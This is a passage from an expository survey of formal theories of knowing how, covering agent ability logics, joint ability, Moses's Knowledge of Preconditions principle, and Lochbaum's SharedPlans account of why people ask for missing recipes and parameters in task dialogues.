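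According to Lespérance and colleagues, Levesque's executor is very dumb. It doesn't reason about how the world changes or even remember what its sensors have told it, so a program in Levesque's language can branch only on the result of the sensing action immediately before. One can write plan D in this language but not plan A, because plan A tests for the treasure without looking first. A robot therefore knows how to execute any plan written in the language. Lin and Levesque proved in 1998 that any goal an agent can effectively achieve is also achievable with a program in this language, so a robot this simple can reach the same goals as a cleverer one, provided that someone else has written its program.

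### Planning from a knowledge base

Lespérance and Levesque later returned to the tree in two papers with Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sebastian Sardina. They considered an agent with a knowledge base, which is a set of statements about the world and how actions change it. A natural design is for the agent to choose its next action based on what the knowledge base entails, meaning what must be true if all its statements are. When the agent plans ahead, it also has to anticipate what its sensors may report, and the natural approach is to prepare for every report that is consistent with the knowledge base.

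De Giacomo, Lesperance and colleagues, in *On Deliberation under Incomplete Information*, showed that an account of this kind fails for the tree. They defined the program-and-history pairs for which an agent knows how to proceed as the smallest set that meets two conditions:

1. The set includes every pair in which the knowledge base entails that the program has finished.
2. The set includes a pair if the knowledge base entails which action the program prescribes next and, for every consistent sensor report after that action, the set also includes the pair that results.

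Suppose the program is to keep chopping and looking while the tree is standing. After any number of rounds, the knowledge base is consistent with the next look showing the tree still standing, so the definition requires the agent to be prepared for an endless series of such reports. The knowledge base also entails that a finite number of strokes will fell the tree, so the endless series is impossible, although every finite part of it is possible. By this definition, the woodcutter doesn't know how to execute the program.

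Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, explained the error by comparing the knowledge base with an actual environment. Each consistency check can accept a report from a different possible environment. A report that the tree is still standing after two strokes may come from an environment where it needs three, and the next report from one where it needs four. A real woodcutter faces one particular tree, which needs a fixed number of strokes even if the woodcutter doesn't know that number.

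The repair is to test the program in one possible environment at a time, with all sensor reports coming from that environment. An agent knows how to execute the program if it terminates in every environment compatible with the knowledge base. The agent must still choose each action based on what the knowledge base entails. In the tree example, each environment has its own number of strokes, and the program ends after that many rounds.

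The repaired definition also uses a least fixed point, the smallest set that meets its conditions, so using one is not a mistake in itself. Within one environment, the program is a fixed number of steps from the end, and the construction can work backwards through them. It fails only when each step must allow for all the environments at once.

Programs that leave choices open need a further condition. Suppose the treasure hunter has no window and the instruction is to open one of the doors and end up at the treasure. The agent can choose door 1 if the treasure is behind door 1, and door 2 if it is behind door 2. Checking each environment separately would therefore imply that the agent knows how to follow the instruction, even though it cannot tell which door to open. De Giacomo and colleagues instead require a single program, with no open choices, that the agent can execute in every environment.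 Lespérance and colleagues had ensured the same thing by requiring a single action selection function.

In a longer version of the second paper, Sardiña and colleagues define ability the same way, as having such a program that is sure to end with the goal achieved. By this definition, the woodcutter can fell the tree. They also distinguish "angelic" knowing how, in which the agent makes the choices, from "demonic" knowing how, in which the program has to work however the choices turn out. These correspond roughly to the smart and dumb notions. The two papers left open exactly how the new definitions relate to the older ones based on knowledge.

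The failure affects planning programs, because many of them, including Petrick and Bacchus's planner, search through states of knowledge in this way. Sardina and colleagues proved that whenever the unrepaired account implies that an agent knows how to do something, a plan without loops would also do it. The account therefore recognizes only problems that the agent can solve within a number of steps it can bound in advance. The researchers concluded that this may be perfectly acceptable for a working planner, but "as a semantics or specification, it is wrong".

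In practice, the number of steps is often bounded. If the woodcutter knows that no tree takes more than 10,000 strokes, the unrepaired account gives the right answer, since the woodcutter only has to be prepared for a limited series of reports. But the corresponding plan without loops has a separate branch for each number of strokes at which the tree might fall. A person would instead keep chopping and looking until the tree is down, a plan that fits on one line and doesn't mention the bound.

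## Is it enough to know that some way exists?

Suppose that a lottery has 100 tickets and you know that exactly one of them wins. You know that there is a ticket that would win you the prize, but there is no ticket that you know would win it. The two statements differ only in the order of "know" and "there is":

```
Know(you, ∃t wins(t))      true
∃t Know(you, wins(t))      false
```

The difference seen with Ann's combination and the woodcutter's number of strokes also applies to whole ways of reaching a goal. In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017) contrast Know ∃x φ(x) with ∃x Know φ(x), where φ(x) means "x is a way to reach the goal". Philosophers call the first the *de dicto* reading of "knows a way" and the second the *de re* reading. The *de re* reading implies the *de dicto* one, but the *de dicto* reading does not imply the *de re* one. Fervari and colleagues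 count only the *de re* reading as knowing how.

A way may also exist without the agent knowing that it does. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use a separate operator for each of the three cases. Their example is a traveller at a fork, where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. What she knows depends on what she finds there:

| Statement | No sign | A sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death | A map |
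|---|---|---|---|
| She has a way to reach prosperity (S) | true | true | true |
| She knows that she has one (KS) | false | true | true |
| There is a way that she knows leads there (H) | false | false | true |

She learns from the sign that the choice matters, which may be a reason to look for a map, but she doesn't learn which road to take.

Whether the *de re* reading holds also depends on which acts are available. If you can afford all 100 lottery tickets, buying them all is a single act that you know will win, even though you don't know which ticket is the winner.

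### One plan for every possible state

Most of the theories so far define ability by combining separate notions of knowledge and action. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, instead treats knowing how as a single operator, Kh(p, q), which means that the agent knows how to bring about q given p.

Kh(p, q) includes the condition p because people often know how to do things that they can't do at the moment. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, and a cook who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake. According to Wang, such claims have an unstated condition, for example that the cook has the ingredients. The truth of Kh(p, q) therefore doesn't depend on the agent's current situation, unlike the truth of Can in the theories of Moore and of Lespérance and colleagues.

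The models consist of states, with arrows that show where each action may lead. They represent what the agent knows about its own actions. Put into words, the truth condition is:

```
Kh(p, q) is true  ⇔  there is a sequence of actions such that,
                     from every state in which p holds,
                       the sequence never gets stuck, and
                       q holds in every state where it may end
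```

Wang illustrates this with a floor plan, of which this is a smaller version. You are in room 1 or room 2 and don't know which. You can move only right or up, and the rooms with an asterisk are safe:

```
A       B*      C*
|       |       |
1 ----- 2 ----- 3
```

| Plan | From room 1 | From room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| up | A, not safe | B, safe |
| right, then up | B, safe | C, safe |

You know how to reach safety, because "right, then up" works from both rooms. You don't need to find out where you are, and at the end you still don't know whether you are in B or C.

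Now suppose the stairs from room 3 to C are blocked. From room 1, "right, then up" still works, and from room 2, "up" works, so you know some plan will get you to safety. But "up" fails from room 1, and "right, then up" leaves you stuck if you start in room 2, so no single plan works from both. Wang describes a doctor in the same position. One cause of a symptom calls for treatment *a* followed by *b*, the other calls for *b* followed by *a*, and a wrong treatment may kill the patient. A doctor who knows only the symptom doesn't know how to cure it.

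The truth condition begins with "there is a sequence" and continues with "from every state". If the order were reversed, a different sequence could work from each state, and the operator would express only that the agent knows that some plan will work.

### How know-how combines

Wang gives a complete set of axioms for this operator. The most important one states that know-how composes:

Kh(p, r) ∧ Kh(r, q) → Kh(p, q)

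If you know how to get to the safe from anywhere in the house, and how to open it once you are there, then you know how to open it from anywhere in the house. The proof puts the second sequence of actions after the first. The first always ends in some r-state, and the second works from *every* r-state, so the agent doesn't have to know which one it has reached.

Another axiom allows the empty plan. If q holds in every state where p holds, then Kh(p, q) is true, because the agent can bring about q by doing nothing. Wang admits that this may not suit philosophers, since nobody would say they know how to digest by doing nothing, and defines a stronger operator that excludes such cases.

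Knowing how to achieve each of two goals doesn't imply knowing how to achieve both at once. Kh(p, q) and Kh(p, r) may rest on different plans, and carrying out one may rule out the other. Fervari and colleagues give the example of someone who knows how to get drunk and how to drive, but not how to drive when drunk.

### Strategies that use what the agent learns

An agent following a fixed sequence of actions can't respond to what it learns along the way, so Fervari and colleagues replace sequences with strategies. In their example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If there is one, surgery will cure it, but pills might not. The doctor can also test for the allergy.

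A strategy assigns an action to each set of states that the agent can't tell apart:

```
before the test, {allergy, no allergy}   →  test
after the test,  {no allergy}            →  pills
after the test,  {allergy}               →  surgery
```

An agent knows how to achieve a goal if some strategy always ends after finitely many steps with the agent knowing that the goal holds. The doctor therefore knows how to cure the pain, but without the test would know only that some treatment would cure it.

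This language also has an operator K for knowing *that*, so it can express how the two kinds of knowledge are related. Here Kh has only one argument, the goal, because the agent starts from its present situation:

- Kh p → K Kh p: an agent that knows how to achieve p knows that it knows how.
- Kh Kh p → Kh p: an agent that knows how to reach a state in which it will know how to achieve p already knows how to achieve p.

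The lower axiom covers Ann if she knows that the combination is on a piece of paper and how to get to it. The upper axiom is harder to accept when applied to people, since the hesitant cyclist may know how to ride and still doubt it.

### Uniform strategies

Logics of games, which describe what players can force to happen, have a similar requirement. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all states the player can't tell apart. A card player can't follow the strategy "lead the ace if my opponent holds the king, otherwise lead the two" without seeing the opponent's hand. The strategies of Fervari and colleagues are uniform by definition, since they assign actions to sets of states that the agent can't tell apart.

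Uniformity alone doesn't give know-how. "Buy ticket 37" is a uniform strategy because it prescribes the same act whichever ticket is going to win. There is such a strategy for every ticket, and one of them will win, so you know that a uniform winning strategy exists. But you still don't know which ticket to buy. Fervari and colleagues credit Jamroga and Ågotnes with this observation. To give know-how, a strategy must also succeed from every state that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one, and "buy ticket 37" succeeds only from the states in which 37 wins.

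The prescribed action must also be possible in all those states. Otherwise an impossible action would count as a success, because it has no bad outcomes.

An agent's memory may affect which situations it can tell apart. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, the traveller chooses between two trails, which lead to two forks that look alike. At one fork the left road leads to prosperity, and at the other the right road does. If she remembers which trail she took, she knows which road to take. Naumov and Tao assume that an agent has only the memories included in its present state, and in this example she has forgotten the trail. She then knows that one of the roads leads to prosperity, but no longer knows which. If the left road led to prosperity at both forks, she would know which road to take even without remembering the trail.

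### Know-how in agents that react

Singh's *Know-How*, which rejects plan-based accounts for agents that mainly react to events, defines know-how through trees of actions. A tree consists of one action and a set of smaller trees, from which the agent chooses after it has seen how the action turned out:

```
Empty tree:              the agent knows that the goal holds.
One action a:            the agent knows that a is possible, and that after a
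                         it will know that the goal holds.
a, then smaller trees:   the agent knows that a is possible, and that after a
                         it will know how to reach the goal by one of these trees.
```

An agent knows how to achieve a goal if there is a tree of this kind for it. The agent doesn't need to store the tree or be able to describe it, because the tree is only the theorist's record of the choices the agent would make. A cleaning robot might follow the single rule of turning whenever its bumper touches something, and contain nothing like a plan for leaving the room. It can still know how to leave if its internal state at each point is enough to determine a move that works.

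Singh's definition doesn't use a plan, but it keeps Moore's requirement that the agent know at every step what to do next. It also requires the trees to be finite in depth, which excludes the woodcutter, who can't put a limit on the number of strokes. The definition by Fervari and colleagues also excludes the woodcutter, for the same reason as the account that De Giacomo and colleagues repaired.

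Singh defines know-how relative to a particular situation, so by this definition a cook without sugar doesn't know how to bake a cake at that moment. To get closer to ordinary usage, Singh defines *reliable* know-how as know-how in every possible situation. This is too strict, since no cook could bake a cake in a burning kitchen, and Singh notes that it would be more natural to select the relevant situations. The condition p in Wang's operator selects them.

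### Groups and joint ability

Naumov and Tao's logic also covers coalitions whose members pool what they know. A coalition can't tell two states apart only if none of its members can. In one example, three agents vote to go left or right, and the majority decides. Left leads to the goal in state 1, and right leads to it in states 2 and 3. The actual state is 2. Agent A confuses states 1 and 2, C confuses 2 and 3, and B can't tell any of them apart. Any two agents can decide the vote, but not every pair knows how to use it:

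| Coalition | States it considers possible | Does it know how to reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 2 | no, because the states call for different votes |
| B and C | 2 and 3 | yes, by voting right |
| A and C | 2 | yes, by voting right |

When each strategy is a single joint move, if one coalition knows how to ensure p and another, with no members in common, knows how to ensure q, then together they know how to ensure both. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, show that this does not always hold for strategies with several steps. The two coalitions may need different numbers of steps, so one goal may no longer hold when the other is reached. Their actions may also be incompatible, as when one opens a door and the other closes it.

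A group can also know how to do something that none of its members individually knows how to do. In Liu and Wang's examples, two people can move a couch that neither could move alone. If one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove a theorem from it, together they know how to prove the theorem.

Pooling knowledge in this way takes for granted that the members can talk and agree on a plan. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, asked what a team can achieve if its members can't agree on a plan beforehand. In their examples, agent P acts first and agent Q, who sees what P did, acts second. Suppose that P has seen how a coin landed, that Q hasn't but knows that P has, and that each may press a button or not. Compare two goals:

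| Goal | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | P presses and Q does not | P does not press and Q does |
| Loose | Q does not press, whatever P does | Q presses, whatever P does |

The team can achieve the strict goal but not the loose one, even though any pair of moves that meets the strict goal also meets the loose one. The strict goal determines what P must do, so Q can tell from P's move how the coin landed, and Q does the opposite of P. With the loose goal, P could press to signal heads or press to signal tails. Either code would work if both agents used it, but Q cannot know which one P has chosen.

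Ghaderi and colleagues define joint ability by repeated elimination. Each agent starts with all the strategies it could follow. It discards a strategy if it believes that another does at least as well against everything its partners might still do, and that the reverse is not true. The agents repeat this until they can discard no more. The team is jointly able to reach the goal if *every* combination of the remaining strategies succeeds. For the loose goal, both codes survive and a mixture of the two fails, so the team is not jointly able to reach it.

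Even for the strict goal, it isn't enough for Q to believe correctly that P has seen the coin. Suppose the coin landed heads and P knows this, but Q is certain that P saw tails. Q then expects P not to press, and has no reason to prefer any particular response if P does.

### Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, starts from the rules that actions must satisfy. Suppose a bank's cash machines may pay only customers with enough credit. If a machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse even Alice, who has plenty of money, because it can't distinguish her from a customer who has none. The rule is only about the state of the account, but to obey it, a machine must *know* that a customer has enough credit before it pays.

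Moses's general principle is that if P is a necessary condition for an agent's doing an action, then the agent's knowing P is also a necessary condition. It depends on three definitions:

- P is *necessary* for the action if, in every possible history of the system, the agent does the action only when P holds.
- The agent *knows* P if P holds at every possible moment at which the agent's local state, the information it has to act on, is the same as now.
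- The action is *conscious* if the agent's local state completely determines whether it does it.

The principle holds for every conscious action. To prove this, suppose the agent does the action without knowing P. Then there is a possible moment at which its local state is the same but P is false. Since the agent's local state determines what it does, the agent does the action at that moment too. P is therefore not a necessary condition for the action.

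What it takes to know P depends on the rest of the system. Suppose four agents in a row each have a number, and agent 1 must print the largest. Agent 1 has 75 and receives 100 from agent 2. Agent 1 now knows the maximum if each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, but not if agent 2 was only reporting its own number. Even if agent 1 has all four numbers, it doesn't know the maximum unless it also knows there is no fifth agent.

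The principle has stronger consequences when agents must act together. In the firing squad problem, all the agents must fire at the same moment, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message. By the principle, Bob must know that the message has arrived before he can fire. Since Alice fires only when Bob does, his knowledge is also a necessary condition for her to fire, so she must know that he knows. Bob must then know that she knows this, and so on without end. The agents therefore need common knowledge of the message. If every message takes exactly one second, and everyone knows this, the agent that receives "go" can tell the others and they can all fire one second later. If messages can get lost, common knowledge may be impossible to reach, in which case no method will solve the problem.

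The principle doesn't apply to actions that are not conscious in Moses's sense. Suppose the cash machine sends a "pay" command for every customer, and a circuit in the vault blocks the payment if the customer's credit is bad. Good credit is then necessary for the machine to pay out, but the machine doesn't know whether the customer has it. A combination lock works like this circuit. A thief can open a safe with a lucky guess, without knowing the combination, because the thief's information affects only what the thief dials, and the lock determines whether that opens the safe.

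The conclusion also fails if the condition is not strictly necessary. Moses notes that if a legal system jails only guilty people, its judges must know that the people they jail are guilty. Actual courts sometimes jail innocent people, so the principle does not show that their judges know this.

Knowledge in this sense also requires very little of the knower. Moses accepts that a light switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. The principle therefore identifies what information an agent's state must carry when it acts, but leaves open whether the agent could use that information to work out what to do.

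### What these logics leave out

In the logics of Wang and of Fervari and colleagues, a formula can express that the agent has a plan that works, but not which plan it is. Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete*, regard this simplicity as a major appeal of Wang's logic. But the logic can't distinguish a locksmith who opens safes by finding the combination from one who drills through the door, because the same formula is true of both.

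Their proof shows how little the operator requires of a recipe. A list of know-how claims is consistent if each claim has a goal that holds in some state, or a condition that holds in none. One can then make all the claims true together by inventing one action for each, which leads directly from the states where its condition holds to states where its goal holds. Because the logic does not distinguish complex acts from basic-level ones, "The agent knows how to build a cathedral" is then true because building a cathedral is a single step.

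This also explains the unusual result that checking whether a know-how formula is true in a *given* model is potentially computationally harder than checking whether it is true in *some* model. In a given model the actions are fixed, and one has to search for a sequence of them that works, which may be very long. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete* (2026) settles how hard the first task is for Liu and Wang's groups, but leaves the difficulty of the second open.

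The logic also leaves out the parameters of actions, so "dial 11L-22R-33L" and "dial 11L-22R-44L" are just two labels on arrows. It can express that Ann doesn't know how to open the safe, but not that she lacks the last number. Unlike Moore's and Lochbaum's theories, it therefore gives no basis for deriving a goal of finding out that number.

The operator also counts agents as knowing how in too many cases. Wang points out that an agent qualifies whenever a good plan exists among the actions it knows about, even if it would never think of the plan. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (2021) addresses part of this problem by adding a relation that links plans the agent can't tell apart. For example, a cook may not see any difference between adding the butter before the eggs and adding it after them. If only one order works, having that plan available is not enough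 for the cook to know how to make the sauce.

Another extension restores part of a recipe by adding a third argument to the operator. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) describes this argument as a condition the agent must maintain along the way, such as not waking the guard while opening the safe.

All these operators require a plan that never fails. Doctors know how to treat many diseases with drugs that work for most patients, but by this standard they don't know how to treat those diseases. Wang left versions with probabilities to later work. Those versions still wouldn't name the plan, so they couldn't express what someone who knows how to open the safe would have to tell someone who doesn't.

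## How do agents get a missing recipe or parameter from one another?

Someone who lacks a recipe or a parameter can often get it by asking. Lochbaum used the has-recipe and identify-parameters conditions to explain why people ask such questions during a task. The main example is a dialogue Barbara Grosz published in 1974, in which an expert helps an apprentice take the pump off an air compressor. The expert is in another room and can only give instructions.

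The expert tells the apprentice to remove the flywheel first. The apprentice is missing a recipe and asks, "How do I remove the flywheel?" The expert supplies one with two steps, loosening the two screws that hold the flywheel to its shaft and then pulling it off. The apprentice agrees but can find only one screw, so is now missing a parameter, and asks, "Where's the other one?" The expert says it is on the flywheel's hub.

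The apprentice already has an accurate description of the missing screw, since only one other screw holds the flywheel to the shaft. But the apprentice can't work out from that description where to put the Allen key. The apprentice doesn't ask about the screws when the expert mentions them, presumably because the apprentice expects to find both. The timing of the question therefore also makes sense if the knowledge preconditions are about belief.

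### Planning together

Lochbaum's explanation depends on the theory of SharedPlans, which Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed in 1990 and which Grosz later extended with Sarit Kraus. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use the example of Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They have a full SharedPlan for dinner when they meet these conditions:

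- They mutually believe that a particular recipe is a way of making dinner.
- Kate intends to make the appetizer, believes that she can, and has a full plan for it. The same is true of Dan and the lasagna.
- They mutually believe that they can make the dessert together, and have a full SharedPlan for it.
- They mutually believe that all these plans are in place, and each is committed to the other's success.

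Agents don't have to know the details of each other's plans, so Dan can make the lasagna without telling Kate his recipe. But their plans must not conflict. If they own only one lasagna pan, Kate can't decide to make spinach squares in it while Dan needs it.

The theory uses two kinds of intention to express this. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer (Int.To), which commits her to working out how to do it and then doing it. She also intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna (Int.Th). This doesn't commit her to working out how to make lasagna, but it rules out plans that would stop him and gives her a reason to help if he has trouble. Each belief and intention belongs to one of the two people, so the theory doesn't involve a group mind.

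Until agents meet all the conditions for a full SharedPlan, they have only a partial one. Lochbaum proposed that people working together talk to fill in what is missing. In Grosz and Kraus's 1993 version, an agent's belief that it could perform an act explicitly concerned only physical preconditions. Lochbaum added the two knowledge preconditions, so a missing recipe or parameter also leaves a gap in the plan.

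### The purpose of a question

Lochbaum divides a dialogue into segments, each with a purpose. The purpose is an intention, held by whoever starts the segment, that the participants form a full SharedPlan (FSP) for something. If e is the expert and a the apprentice, we can write the purposes in the flywheel dialogue like this, leaving out times:

```
Whole dialogue:     Int.Th(e, FSP({a, e}, remove(pump, {a})))

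Flywheel question:  Int.Th(a, FSP({a, e},
                       Achieve(has.recipe(a, remove(flywheel, {a}), R))))

Screw question:     Int.Th(a, FSP({a, e},
                       Achieve(has.sat.descr(a, screw, F(loosen, screw)))))
```

Achieve turns a state of affairs into the act of bringing it about, so the middle formula means that the apprentice intends the two of them to collaborate on getting the apprentice a recipe for removing the flywheel. Likewise, the last formula means that the apprentice intends them to collaborate on getting the apprentice a description of the screw that is good enough for loosening it.

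One plan is *subsidiary* to another if completing it helps to complete the other. The apprentice needs a recipe to remove the flywheel, and has to remove the flywheel to remove the pump, so the plan to get the recipe is subsidiary to the plan to remove the pump. The question about the screw is one step further from removing the pump. The apprentice needs a description of the screw to loosen it, has to loosen it to remove the flywheel, and has to remove the flywheel to get at the pump.

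The two questions are therefore related through the larger task, but neither is part of the other. Lochbaum derives this by separating the condition of having a recipe from that of identifying its parameters. If having a recipe required identifying its parameters, finding the screw would be part of getting the recipe. The question about the recipe still usually comes first, because someone has to know that there are screws to loosen before asking where they are. But Lochbaum notes that a person being told a recipe may interrupt to ask about an object before hearing the remaining steps.

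Sometimes both people need the recipe. In another of Lochbaum's examples, two people have to maintain a computer in a network, and one asks, "How shall we proceed?" They settle on moving the computer's traffic elsewhere and then replacing the computer with a higher-capacity switch. A SharedPlan requires them to have mutual belief in one recipe, so such a question can arise even when each of them already knows a way to do the job.

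### How a hearer works out what an utterance is for

A hearer has to decide whether an utterance opens a new segment, completes the current one or advances it. In Lochbaum's model, the hearer keeps a stack of the SharedPlans that are not yet complete, with the current one on top. After each utterance, the hearer goes through these steps:

1. **Take note of the content.** Assume that it is now mutual belief that the speaker believes what they said.
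2. **Check whether the utterance opens a segment.** If it indicates a new SharedPlan, attribute to the speaker the intention to form that plan. Then look for a plan on the stack that the new one would help to complete, and decide whether to join in. If there is no such plan, treat the utterance as an interruption.
3. **Check whether it completes the segment.** If the speaker seems to think that the current plan is complete, check whether all the necessary beliefs and intentions are in place. If they are, remove the plan from the stack.
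4. **Otherwise, treat it as advancing the segment.** Assume that the speaker thinks it is relevant to the current plan, and work out how.
5. **Respond.** If this succeeds, signal agreement and update the plans. If not, ask the speaker or disagree.

The hearer uses a default rule to recognize an opening. If the speaker conveys a desire for some act and believes that the two of them can perform it together, the hearer assumes that the speaker intends them to form a SharedPlan for it. The condition about acting together excludes cases in which the speaker wants to act alone or wants the hearer to act alone.

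When the apprentice asks how to remove the flywheel, the expert applies this rule and concludes that the apprentice wants to collaborate on getting a recipe. This new plan would help to complete the plan to remove the pump, which is already on the stack, so the expert understands why the apprentice asked and puts the new plan on top. The instructions about the screws advance the new plan, and the apprentice's "OK" completes it. The expert then removes it from the stack, so the plan to remove the pump is on top again when the apprentice asks about the screw.

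The hearer works out how an utterance advances a plan by picking a recipe they know for the current act, looking for a component act that matches the one the speaker mentioned, and checking that the recipe's constraints are consistent with everything agreed so far. If this fails, the hearer tries another recipe. Getting a recipe is itself an act with its own recipes, such as looking up the procedure in a manual or having someone describe it, so the apprentice can recognize the expert's instructions as an answer.

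If no recipe fits, the two people have different beliefs about the task. For example, the apprentice might propose to take off a part that has nothing to do with the pump. The expert can't fit that step into any recipe, and so can correct the mistake instead of helping with it.

### Why the reason for a question matters

Lochbaum adopts Sidner and David Israel's idea that a hearer must answer "Why did the speaker say that to me?" If the apprentice asked about the second screw in order to buy a replacement, a part number would be a good answer and "on the hub" would be useless. The right answer to the same question therefore depends on which act the screw is a parameter of.

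The network example shows that the reason for a question affects which object the hearer should choose, as well as how to describe it. When the two people need another computer to take the traffic, one of them puts up a diagram and suggests node41. Lochbaum points out that a computer close to the one under maintenance may be a better choice than a distant one with less traffic. Someone who answered only the literal question, which computers could take the traffic, might miss this.

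A hearer can also go wrong when the obstacle is physical. In one dialogue, a user editing a diagram of concepts on a screen asks the system to display the concept "employee", finds no room below it for a new item, and asks the system to move it up. A system that recognized only the need for space might clear the screen, but the user needs to see "employee" to add the new item to it.

The system may have to revise its view of the task to understand this request. Lochbaum supposes that it initially expects the user to delete something from the diagram. No step in the recipe for deleting involves fitting anything in, so the system switches to the recipe for adding an item, which requires free space. The user's complaint and the request that follows it then make sense.

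### Rival accounts

Other researchers had already explained questions by the plans behind them. According to Lochbaum, James Allen and Raymond Perrault's 1980 work dealt with single utterances. In this tradition, a hearer reasons with rules that link actions to their preconditions and effects. Allen stated one such rule in 1983, that a speaker who wants P may want to perform an action that has P as a precondition. If the apprentice says they want the power off, the expert can infer that the apprentice may want to work on the compressor, and offer help with that.

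These rules explain how a hearer can respond to a goal that the speaker didn't mention. They are less suited to a speaker who is mistaken about how to do something. Each rule is stated in terms of what the hearer believes the speaker wants, but the reasoning covers only which preconditions belong to which actions. In Lochbaum's model, by contrast, the hearer distinguishes the speaker's beliefs about recipes from its own.

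Diane Litman and Allen (1987) added *discourse plans*, which represent what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as introducing a plan, correcting one or identifying a parameter. These refer to *domain plans*, which are about the task. Lynn Lambert and Sandra Carberry (1991) added *problem-solving plans* for the process of constructing a domain plan. Lochbaum matches the categories of these accounts roughly as follows:

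| Account | "How do I remove the flywheel?" | "Where's the other one?" |
|---|---|---|
| Litman and Allen | introduce a plan | identify a parameter |
| Lambert and Carberry | build a plan | give a value to a variable |
| Lochbaum | SharedPlan to achieve has.recipe | SharedPlan to achieve has.sat.descr |

Litman and Allen's account explains how a clarification or correction is connected to the task. Lochbaum objects that it describes what the speaker is doing but not why. Litman and Allen's plan for identifying a parameter must refer to another plan that contains the parameter, but it does not represent the agent's need to identify the parameter to act. They mention this purpose in their English description but leave it out of the formal definition. Even if the definition included it, Lochbaum would still object that the result describes an action and not the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

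Lambert and Carberry's account explains how two people can construct a plan by talking, but Lochbaum finds a circularity in it. The account requires both agents to know an act's component acts before they start building a plan for it, but finding these out is part of building the plan. Taken literally, it implies that an apprentice who doesn't know how to remove a flywheel could not start building a plan with an expert for removing it. Lambert and Carberry's program still runs because the way it links plans together never brings out the circularity.

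Lochbaum also objects that these models link each utterance to an earlier one without grouping utterances into segments. In one of Lambert and Carberry's examples, a speaker who has just heard that Dr. Smith teaches an architecture course objects that Dr. Brown teaches it, and later that Dr. Smith is a theory person. Lochbaum treats these as two separate challenges to the same answer, because deleting either one leaves a dialogue that still makes sense. On Lochbaum's reading, Lambert and Carberry's analysis doesn't separate them.

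Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson, in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, found SharedPlans too coarse for a program that has to interpret one utterance at a time, because a single operation in the theory, in which a group works out the details of a plan, may take many utterances. They also object that the theory models how people make a plan together but not how they carry it out together. This matters in the flywheel example because the apprentice discovers that a screw is missing only after starting work.

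Blaylock and colleagues model each utterance as an attempt to change what the participants have jointly settled. Either participant can propose a change, add to a proposal, accept it or reject it. In one example, a system tells a patient to take a pill, and the patient asks where the medicine is. The question keeps the proposal open and starts a joint effort to find the medicine. When the system answers, the patient says "OK", which settles both matters. Lochbaum's theory explains why the patient needs the location, while this model represents whether the patient has agreed to take the pill. Blaylock and colleagues regard the two as compatible.

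### What researchers built

Lochbaum implemented the theory in a system in 1994. The system interprets utterances about a single action and reasons only about that action, so it does not cover warnings or sentences that relate several actions. The default rule works only if the speaker makes clear at the start of a segment what they want to collaborate on. When the system can't find a place for an act, it reports which recipe it tried and why that recipe failed, but it doesn't negotiate. Lochbaum left the planning of the system's own utterances largely to later work.

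Lochbaum supported the theory by analyzing a few dialogues from earlier research, chosen to show how the rival accounts differ. Neither of Lochbaum's papers measures how often the program interprets new dialogues correctly. The analyses show that the theory can explain these questions, but not how well it would work on ordinary conversation.

Charles Rich and Sidner used the approach in COLLAGEN, a system that helps people use software. COLLAGEN avoids having to interpret free English by offering the user a menu of things to say, based on the current state of the plan. According to Blaylock and colleagues, the options include "How do I...?" for asking about the steps of a task and "Where are we?" for a summary of progress. A user who is missing a recipe can therefore ask for it from the menu. Blaylock and colleagues used their own model in the dialogue system TRIPS, but described the parts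 that recognize intentions and plan replies as still quite underdeveloped.

### What the asker must know

Just as John had to know that the combination was on the piece of paper, the apprentice has to know, or at least believe, that the expert knows where the screw is. Stone (2001), in *Representing Communicative Intentions in Collaborative Conversational Agents*, makes this explicit by treating a question and its answer as one joint plan. In the main example, X asks whether Y wants a small or a large one. X has to know this before asking:

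Know(X, Know(Y, Y wants small) ∨ Know(Y, Y wants large))

X doesn't know which half of the statement is true, but knows that Y does. Similarly, the apprentice must know that the expert knows where the screw is, written Know(a, ∃x Know(e, location(screw) = x)), but doesn't need to know where it is.

Stone applies the same idea to physical work. Suppose X peels potatoes and Y then cuts them into pieces that will cook evenly. When X starts, nobody has to know how to cut a particular potato. Y must know by Y's turn, and X only needs to know that Y will. In Stone's theory, as in Moore's, whoever acts next must know what to do, but a different person may act at each step. Stone implemented these representations in a simple prototype.

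### Getting someone else to do it

An agent that lacks a recipe can also have someone else perform the act. The nurse who plans to ask Kathy about appendicitis doesn't have to learn Kathy's rule for diagnosing it if Kathy is willing to examine the patient. Morgenstern wanted to cover plans like this, which involve other people.

Grosz and Kraus call this *contracting out*. In their example, Dan decides to make the lasagna himself, except for the noodles. He arranges for Tony to make them in exchange for an evening of child care. Leaving out times and constraints, their definitions for a single agent are:

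```
CC(G, β) ⇔ there are an agent Gc, an act γ and a recipe Rγ such that
              CBA(G, γ, Rγ)  and  GTD(G, γ, Gc, β)

GTD(G, γ, Gc, β) ⇔ if G does γ, then
              Gc intends to do β, and
              there is a recipe Rβ such that CBA(Gc, β, Rβ)
```

CC stands for "can contract", CBA for "can bring about" and GTD for "get to do". G is Dan, Gc is Tony, β is making the noodles, and γ is striking the bargain. A full plan that includes contracting out also requires G to believe that γ will have this effect, to intend to do γ and, unless γ is basic-level, to have a full plan for it. Dan's choice therefore changes what he has to know:

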